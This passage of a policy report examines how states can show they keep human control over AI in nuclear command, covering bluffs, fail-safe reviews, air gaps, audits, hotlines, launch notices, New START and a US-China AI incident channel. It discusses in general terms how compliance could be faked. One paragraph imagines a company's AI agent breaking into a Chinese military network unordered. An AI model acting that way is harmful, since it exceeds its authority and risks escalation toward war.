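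A leader can claim to have switched on an automatic system but leave it off. This would bring some of the advantage of automation without the risk that the system launches by accident. Rivals cannot see the software, so they could not easily disprove the claim.

The claim can change what the rival does even if the rival thinks it almost certainly false. Suppose the rival regards a nuclear strike as 20 times worse than abandoning an ally, and so will back down if it puts the chance of a strike above 5 per cent. Suppose it also thinks a human leader would carry out the threat 2 per cent of the time and a machine 90 per cent of the time. If it puts the chance that the machine is on at q, it will put the overall risk of a strike at 0.02(1 − q) + 0.9q, which passes 5 per cent once q exceeds about 3.4 per cent.

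The bluff is also risky. The rival may attack the warning radars to blind the supposed machine, which could start the war the threat was meant to prevent. The rival may also build up its own forces. In the first British sample, both kinds of explicit nuclear threat raised support for higher defence spending compared with the vague warning.

The longer-lasting damage is that the state's later denials are harder to believe. A state that has frightened a rival with an automatic system will eventually want the rival to believe that the system is off, and it will have only its word to offer. Even if a state has never bluffed, its denials are only partly convincing. A government that automated its launches to frighten others would announce it, so a denial is fairly good evidence that it has no such system. But a denial is poor evidence that it has no system built as insurance, because the Soviet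 Union had one and kept it secret.

Russia's latest statement shows the difficulty. According to Kimball, Moscow's May 2026 report to the NPT review conference said human judgment plays a decisive role in the nuclear field and called this an "immutable constant". Officers in the Perimeter bunker would fit that description, but so might officers who only switch on a more automatic system. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia has a military need for an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

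### Evidence that does not reveal the code

A state that wants rivals to believe it keeps people in control can offer evidence about its rules, people and wiring without revealing its software.

The Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and that the services test such weapons realistically. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, recommends that nuclear states declare limits on AI in their nuclear systems. It also recommends that the United States publish research on fail-safe protocols, procedures that make a system stop safely when something goes wrong.

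A published rule shows that a government has given its own staff a standard, one they could cite against an improper order. Publishing it reveals little as long as the test cases stay secret. A government could still fake compliance by issuing a classified waiver or running a second program that the rule does not cover. A waiver known to twenty people is easier to hide than one that two thousand crew members train under, so rules that apply to large numbers of ordinary officers are more convincing.

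In an internal fail-safe review, a government appoints experts to look for ways its own weapons could be launched by accident, by a rogue officer or because of a false alarm. US Defence Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one in 1990, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Navy later changed its missile submarines so that crews could not launch without a code from outside. Congress required a new review in its defence act for fiscal year 2022, and the Biden administration announced it that year. It covers weapons, command systems and warning systems.

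Little of the new review is public. Washington can therefore prove that it looked for faults but not what it found, and it could hardly publish the findings, since hackers could use them to attack the command system. A government could also fake a review by choosing compliant experts or ignoring their advice. Visible follow-up, such as the submarine codes, is better evidence than the announcement. Unlike every other kind of evidence, a fail-safe review makes the weapons safer even if no rival believes it. An official with a limited budget should probably start with one.

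**Demonstrations of procedure.** A state could invite foreign officers to watch a warning crew receive an alarm from an AI model, compare it with an independent radar and cancel it. The visit would prove that the procedure exists and at least one crew can follow it. It would also show how long the check takes and how many people it involves, which would help an attacker who wanted to overwhelm the crew. The host could fake the demonstration by rehearsing it with software the crew never otherwise uses. Visitors could make that harder by choosing the hour and the crew, or by picking the false alarm from a list the host had approved. Few governments would let them invent the alarm themselves, because a rival would want to learn which inputs fool the model.

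Kimball proposes that warning software stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and that states agree on "firebreaks", points in the command system where nothing can proceed towards nuclear use without a person's approval. Engineers already have data links whose hardware can send information in only one direction. Such a link could pass warnings to a screen in the command post, with no path back to the warning computer and no electronic path to the launch network, so an officer would have to read the screen and act.

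An inspector can see a gap between two machines without reading any code, so an inspection gives better evidence against automatic launch than any written statement. It gives no evidence against the more likely failure, in which an officer believes whatever the screen shows. The inspection would also expose the location of command posts and the routes of their cables, which states are especially reluctant to reveal. A state could reconnect the machines after the inspectors left, or hide a radio link.

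Storing warheads away from missiles is a cruder form of separation, and satellites can partly observe it. No software can launch a warhead in a bunker several kilometres from its missile. Separate storage therefore supports both a no-first-use pledge and a promise of human control. Britain cannot adopt it because its deterrent depends on armed missiles at sea. The United States and Russia would have to give up the ability to launch on warning.

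**Independent audits.** Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check their practices. An auditor could use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A government could publish the hash of its approved warning program, and an auditor could later compute it again on the machine in the command post. A match would prove that the machine had the approved program, but not that the program worked well or that the crew would rely on that machine in a crisis.

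A domestic auditor exposes less to rivals than a foreign one but also convinces them less. The best domestic candidate is a body with a record of embarrassing its own government, such as the US Government Accountability Office, which publishes unclassified versions of its critical reports on weapons programs. Foreign auditors would face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because anyone who sees enough to be sure that a promise is being kept also sees enough to help an attacker.

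Combining these measures helps less than it seems to. If four checks each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the cheat would escape all of them only 24 per cent of the time. But one hidden system in another building could evade every check, making four checks little better than one. Evidence about people partly avoids this weakness, because a hidden system needs operators, who have to train somewhere, and some of them may talk.

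### Whether an unverified pledge is worth making

Sceptics conclude that nobody can verify a pledge about AI in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) suggests limiting physical features of weapons that outsiders can observe, rather than the software. Talmadge and colleagues found that rivals disbelieved no-first-use pledges, even though those rivals could count the missiles. Rivals have even less reason to believe a pledge about software they cannot see.

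The usual reply is that a pledge can change the state that makes it, even if no one else believes it. An instruction to keep an officer's approval in the launch sequence reaches engineers before they design the software. Removing the approval later would require a new contract, new tests and new training, and someone could object at each step. Ustinov's article suggests that even the disbelieved pledge of 1982 affected Soviet training, though the evidence of how much is thin.

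Biological weapons are a harder test of this reply. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before there was any treaty. The United States destroyed its stocks, and Congress later made developing such weapons a crime. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no provision for inspections, and secretly expanded its program. The unverified promise restrained only the government that meant to keep it.

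The same is likely to be true of AI, which makes a pledge less valuable to rivals, though not to the public of the country that makes it. Much also depends on how strongly a state is tempted to automate launch. The United States has submarines that could retaliate days after an attack, so it gives up very little by ruling out automatic launch. A state that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in the first hour gives up more, and its pledge would be worth more to its rivals. North Korea is the clearest example of such a state, and it has written a promise of automatic launch into law.

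## Setting up notifications, data exchanges and talks

Even a government that words its promises carefully and backs them with evidence can frighten a rival by accident, for example by testing a missile without warning. Governments have set up standing arrangements to prevent this, ranging from hotlines, which leaders use when they choose, to treaties with inspections, which oblige states to share information on a schedule.

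### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first long message offering a settlement. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It has always carried text rather than voice, which gives leaders time to translate and think. Either leader can write at any hour, and the message arrives within minutes. A hotline carries only what the sender decides to write, so a leader planning an attack could use it to lie.

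A message is easier to believe when its recipient can check it. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told Moscow over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. Soviet warships in the area could see the aircraft and would soon have found out if this was false, which made the message more credible than a general assurance of peaceful intentions.

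A crisis line is useful only if both sides answer it. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach a senior official. A telephone link between the two defence ministries opened in 2008, but in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials tend to treat the line as a safety measure, whereas Beijing has often refused to hold calls to show displeasure. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum would help most if it named the officers who must answer calls.

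In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff work around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats by satellite. The staff do not negotiate, and leaders do not use the centres to talk to each other. The American centre handles notices under several agreements, and diplomats from the other P5 states toured it in 2012, according to documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

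Staff at the centres exchange routine messages, so they know that the link works and are familiar with how the other side writes. This familiarity helped on 11 September 2001, when American officials used their centre to assure the Kremlin that the heightened American alert was not aimed at Russia. *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites this example in proposing that China open its own centre.

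### Advance notice of missile launches

In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Russia took over the Soviet obligation. The two countries send these notices through their risk reduction centres, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should fall. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. For a submarine launch, the sender has to name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which reveals almost nothing about where the submarine patrols.

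A radar crew notified of a missile test expects one missile on a known path. An attacker could announce a test as cover, but destroying a large nuclear force would take hundreds of missiles, and the crew would see the difference at once.

In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, as it was supposed to, but Russian officials did not pass the notice on to the radar crews. The rocket looked to the crews like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the moment was.

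A warning system that uses AI could fail in the same way if the notices reach neither the software nor the officer who judges its output. Entering them automatically would create another weakness, because a rival could send a false notice to make the software ignore a real attack. Engineers could reduce that danger by having the software discount only a single missile on the announced path.

China and Russia signed their own launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it by ten years in 2020. It covers space rockets and ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but reportedly only when they are launched in the other country's general direction. China has no such agreement with the United States and gives notice when it chooses. In September 2024 it warned the United States and several Pacific governments before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific,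 its first such test there since 1980.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that China had notified Australia, New Zealand and Japan earlier that day. An analyst quoted in *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) believed that Washington had received no notice. But a State Department spokesperson quoted in *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (Frontado, 2026) said that notice arrived a few hours ahead, without key details. The department had no reason to invent a notice, so its account is probably correct.

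A few hours' notice is enough to keep a radar crew calm, if it reaches them. The bigger weakness is that China decides each time whether to give notice. American officers can therefore infer nothing from its absence, whereas an unannounced launch by a state that had promised to announce every one would be a warning sign. For this reason, the State Department has asked China to commit to regular notice of all intercontinental-range missile and space launches, but Beijing has so far refused.

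### New START

The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its most important provisions for transparency, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* and the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), were these:

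| Provision | How often | What the other side learned |
|---|---|---|
| Data update | Every six months | Total deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base |
| Notification | Whenever a missile, launcher or bomber changed location or status; 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the Russian factory at Votkinsk | Where each item was, identified by its own serial marking |
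| Inspection of an active base | Up to ten a year | How many warheads were on one missile, which the inspectors chose |
| Inspection of a storage or repair site | Up to eight a year | Whether missiles and launchers outside the active force matched the declaration |
| Flight-test data | Up to five tests a year | Recordings of the signals that a missile sent during its flight |

The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned how many there were but little about their design.

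Each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed in the treaty's first year, and together they exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States notified Russia, for example, whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. By February 2023 the two governments had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or about six a day.

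The inspections' warhead counts were good at exposing large-scale cheating but poor at exposing a small excess, which would have mattered much less militarily. If Russia had put too many warheads on one missile in ten, a year's ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of those missiles, and three years of checks would have had a 96 per cent chance. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in 50, a year's checks would have had an 18 per cent chance of finding one.

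Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped providing data updates and notifications. The United States then withheld its own.

The effect on American knowledge is unusually well documented. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly. The department could no longer certify Russia's compliance, though it acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

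New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, then said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. That pledge did not restore the treaty's inspections or notifications, so each side has to judge the other's compliance from satellites and its own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warned that without a successor agreement, governments would plan for the worst case.

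The two sides had stopped sharing most of the useful information three years earlier, so the treaty's expiry mainly removed each side's legal right to demand it. The hotline, the risk reduction centres and the 1988 launch notices remained in place after the treaty expired, as did a 1989 agreement that each side give two weeks' notice of a major exercise with heavy bombers. As the treaty lapsed, the two governments also agreed to restore high-level contact between their militaries, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*.

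### Talks about doctrine

Data can show how many missiles a rival has but not when it would fire them. In January and February 1990, senior officers from 35 states in Europe and North America spent three weeks in Vienna explaining their military doctrines and questioning one another. The Warsaw Pact had declared in 1987 that its doctrine was defensive, and NATO officers wanted to know whether its training and equipment had changed to match. The participating states held a second seminar in October 1991 and have held others every few years since.

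The first seminar dealt mainly with conventional forces and produced no agreement, but participants could check what they heard. Soviet divisions were already leaving Eastern Europe, and under the Vienna Document of November 1990 the participating states began exchanging annual figures on their troops, weapons and budgets. Because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, nobody can tell how much of the West's confidence came from the talks and how much from the withdrawals. Participants in a similar seminar on AI in command systems would have no withdrawals or tank counts to compare with the speeches.

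The P5 began their own talks in London in September 2009. According to *The Potential of the P5 Process* (Countryman, 2025), the talks were meant to help the five states understand one another's doctrines, reassure the other NPT members and prepare for disarmament negotiations. Progress on all three aims has been slow.

In 2011 the five governments set up a working group, led by China, to write a glossary of nuclear terms. They published the glossary of more than 200 terms in 2015. Critics pointed out that treaties and other international documents had already defined many of them. The glossary also did not prevent confusion over the most important terms. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and concluded that the two governments meant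 different things by the term.

The 2010 NPT Review Conference encouraged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard reporting form and asked them to report on their disarmament steps in 2014. They delivered the reports on time and used common headings, but each government decided what to put under them. The United States gave its total stockpile, then 4,804 warheads, while China gave no number. Such reports cannot easily correct a rival's estimate, because a state can leave out any figure it wants to hide. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each ended in deadlock over a regional dispute. The 2010 plan is therefore still the latest reporting commitment the treaty's members have agreed on.

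China chaired an expert-level meeting on nuclear doctrines in Dubai in December 2024. The public result was a short press release in which China called the discussion candid and timely. Britain took the chair in September 2025 and held two meetings by December, covering doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce it. Britain also ran a network for young specialists from the five countries.

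Officials met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, with France as chair. By November none of the five governments had described what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In April the French foreign minister had listed the subjects France wanted the five to discuss that year. The list included nuclear testing and strategic stability but not AI. At a separate event in New York on 8 October, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, publicly accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests. Several diplomats found his presentation confrontational.

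The main criticisms are that the five governments meet rarely, never at the level of heads of state, and need consensus even on the date and agenda. Senior officials have not met since December 2021, and the officials who attend now are two ranks lower. Some non-nuclear states also suspect the five of acting as a cartel.

The case for these meetings is that they were the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Countryman reports that some participants find the lower-level discussion more substantive. He recommends nine or ten meetings a year and advises against negotiating a joint statement at each, because drafting takes time away from explanation. This advice is sensible, but because the discussions are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether a meeting was useful.

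### Proposals for AI

Officials and researchers have proposed adapting these instruments to AI. Shared definitions would require the least from governments. They are necessary because, as Su and colleagues warn, "NC3" means mainly software in China, and because the US and Chinese governments use different names for AI. The White House announced in September 2026 that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement on the same talks refers to AI.

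The P5 glossary suggests that definitions should start with the disputed terms. The most useful entries would settle whether a rule-based program from the 1970s counts as AI, and whether "human control" covers the warning as well as the decision. If officials cannot agree, they can publish both meanings, as the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University did for American and Chinese interpretations of AI terms in their unofficial talks. Defining a term reveals no secrets, but an honest definition may show a rival that a promise covers less than the rival had assumed.

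A more demanding proposal is for each state to give the others a list of functions it keeps free of AI. The list might include checking the leader's identity, unlocking the weapons and sending the launch order. States could exchange the lists once a year through the risk reduction centres and give, say, 90 days' notice before removing an item.

A rival can learn from what a state leaves out. If a state lists five of the eight steps between warning and launch, the rival knows which three to investigate. The states could avoid this by first agreeing on a short common form covering the same few steps, so that omitting the others would reveal nothing. No one could verify the answers, but if a state removed an item, a rival could ask about it, whereas today a state can change its software without anyone outside noticing.

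Incident notification has the best precedent. In an agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if someone seemed to be interfering with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty would cover a false report of an attack by an AI model if the error created such a risk. The agreement's weakness is that each government judges the risk for itself. When the training tape caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979, Moscow appears to have learned of it from the press, and Brezhnev then wrote to complain.

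A stricter rule could require notice whenever a false alarm leads a state to raise its alert level, because the rival may see bombers or submarines moving. The notice would explain what the rival saw, as Johnson's message did in 1967, and would have to go out within minutes. Giving the cause would reveal that the model had failed, so the sender might report only the false alarm and the cancelled alert.

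States could also exchange their standards for testing AI. The permissive action link, the electronic lock on American nuclear weapons, is a partial precedent. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, explained the lock's purpose in a public speech without giving its design, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider something similar. A state can likewise explain who may reject a model and how often it is tested while keeping the test cases secret.

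The Trump administration has accepted the principle for civilian AI. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But in September Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News. Officials would have to show that they can share a testing procedure without helping a competitor build a better model.

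### The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Incident notification is the first of these ideas that the two governments have adopted. After their September summit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese government announced one for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, gives both wordings. Each government also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

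Neither announcement defined an incident, named the offices that would send and receive messages, or mentioned nuclear weapons. In mid-November the two countries were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Quartz (2026) had reported that Bessent would lead the American side of the talks. The Treasury has regular contact with Chinese officials, which Pentagon officials have often lacked, but it runs no warning system.

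The channel could still matter for nuclear weapons. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network without anyone ordering it to, Chinese officers might think the intrusion was preparation for an attack on their command system. An early American message could change their minds, particularly if the company then shut the agent down, because Beijing could see that the intrusion had stopped and would not have to rely on the message alone.

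The governments would also need domestic arrangements for such a case. The company would probably notice the problem before any official did, so it would need a legal duty to report it quickly and a contact available at any hour. The Chinese recipient would need a direct line to the officers watching the network, or the message could fail to reach them, as Norway's did in 1995. A hostile state could abuse the channel by describing a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Repeated "accidents" that always reached valuable targets would soon look suspicious, but the first might be believed.

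Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before a crisis. The risk reduction centres offer a precedent, since their staff exchange routine messages all year. If an incident line is used only in emergencies, its operators will be untrained and the two sides will have no agreed vocabulary. They could send each other monthly test messages and reports of minor incidents, beginning with civilian incidents that neither considers secret.

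### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin issued the first joint declaration by the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. The last of the four points in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's statement on nuclear war and promises three-way talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI.

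The declaration gives no date, format or level for the dialogue, as Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* points out. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, promised working-level coordination. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had argued that a commitment with clear orders to start expert talks would be a significant result. The leaders made the commitment but published no orders.

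China has long said that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals deeply before it will join arms control talks. In one sign of movement, Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement before the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said that morning that Chinese officials had responded to a request to stop their build-up by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so Beijing may have moved the condition to private talks rather than dropped it.

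ECFR's commentary identifies launch notification as one of the most feasible next steps. Washington and Moscow already notify each other, as do Moscow and Beijing, so only the American-Chinese link is missing. China has twice shown that it can send a notice to Washington. A Chinese risk reduction centre would provide a fixed point of contact for these notices and could later handle AI incident notices too. ECFR also raises the possibility of all three states observing New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach soon, but warns that the pledge might not last without verification.

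### How to tell whether an exchange works

An official can first ask whether anyone has used the exchange in a crisis. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. The call addressed a specific misperception, reached someone with influence and took place before any shooting. It is unknown whether Li believed Milley, and the fear might have faded anyway.

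India and Pakistan provide the opposite case. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies have a hotline, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan and admitted the accident only two days later. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of missile tests did not apply, because it covers only ballistic missiles. A government embarrassed by its own mistake may stay silent when a message would be most useful, and the same may happen with AI incidents, which will often be embarrassing.

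A second sign of success is that a rival's estimate becomes more accurate. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. American analysts had estimated the size of Soviet explosions partly with formulas from the Nevada test site, but the harder rock at the main Soviet site carried seismic waves more strongly, which made its tests look larger. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's site, and the results supported the seismologists who thought the Soviet tests had been within the limit. The measurements persuaded people because American scientists had made them with their own instruments.

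Disclosed figures are less persuasive without verification. During the 1987 negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union declared fewer SS-20 missiles than some American analysts had estimated. Senator Jesse Helms took the difference as a sign of cheating, though the estimates were just as likely to be wrong. Under the treaty, Soviet crews destroyed 654 SS-20s while American inspectors watched, which was stronger evidence than the declaration. States have not found a comparable way to show one another what their warning software does.

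An exchange also has to continue when relations worsen. In March 2023, a month after Russia suspended New START, a Russian deputy foreign minister said that all notifications had stopped, including those of missile tests. The ministry clarified the next day that launch notices under the 1988 agreement would continue. By contrast, China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, months after their first meeting. Launch notices probably last because they take little effort, expose no weaknesses and protect the sender as well as the receiver. Inspections and high-level talks are easier to give up as a protest. This favours modest measures for AI, such as incident notices, even though a full inspection would reveal more.

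There is fairly clear evidence that exchanges have corrected beliefs about things both sides could measure, such as the size of an explosion or the number of warheads on a missile, but much less evidence that they have changed beliefs about intentions. Governments also tend to set up exchanges when relations are already improving, so the calm that follows may have another cause, and there is no proof of what prevented a war that did not happen.

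A government could collect better evidence than this by having its own analysts write down, before and after a round of talks, what they believe about the rival's doctrine and how likely they think they are to be right. Suppose they first estimate a 40 per cent chance that China would treat a conventional attack on its missile silos as a nuclear one. If their estimate is still 40 per cent after three meetings, and they are no surer of it, they have learned nothing about that question from the talks, however candid the participants found them.
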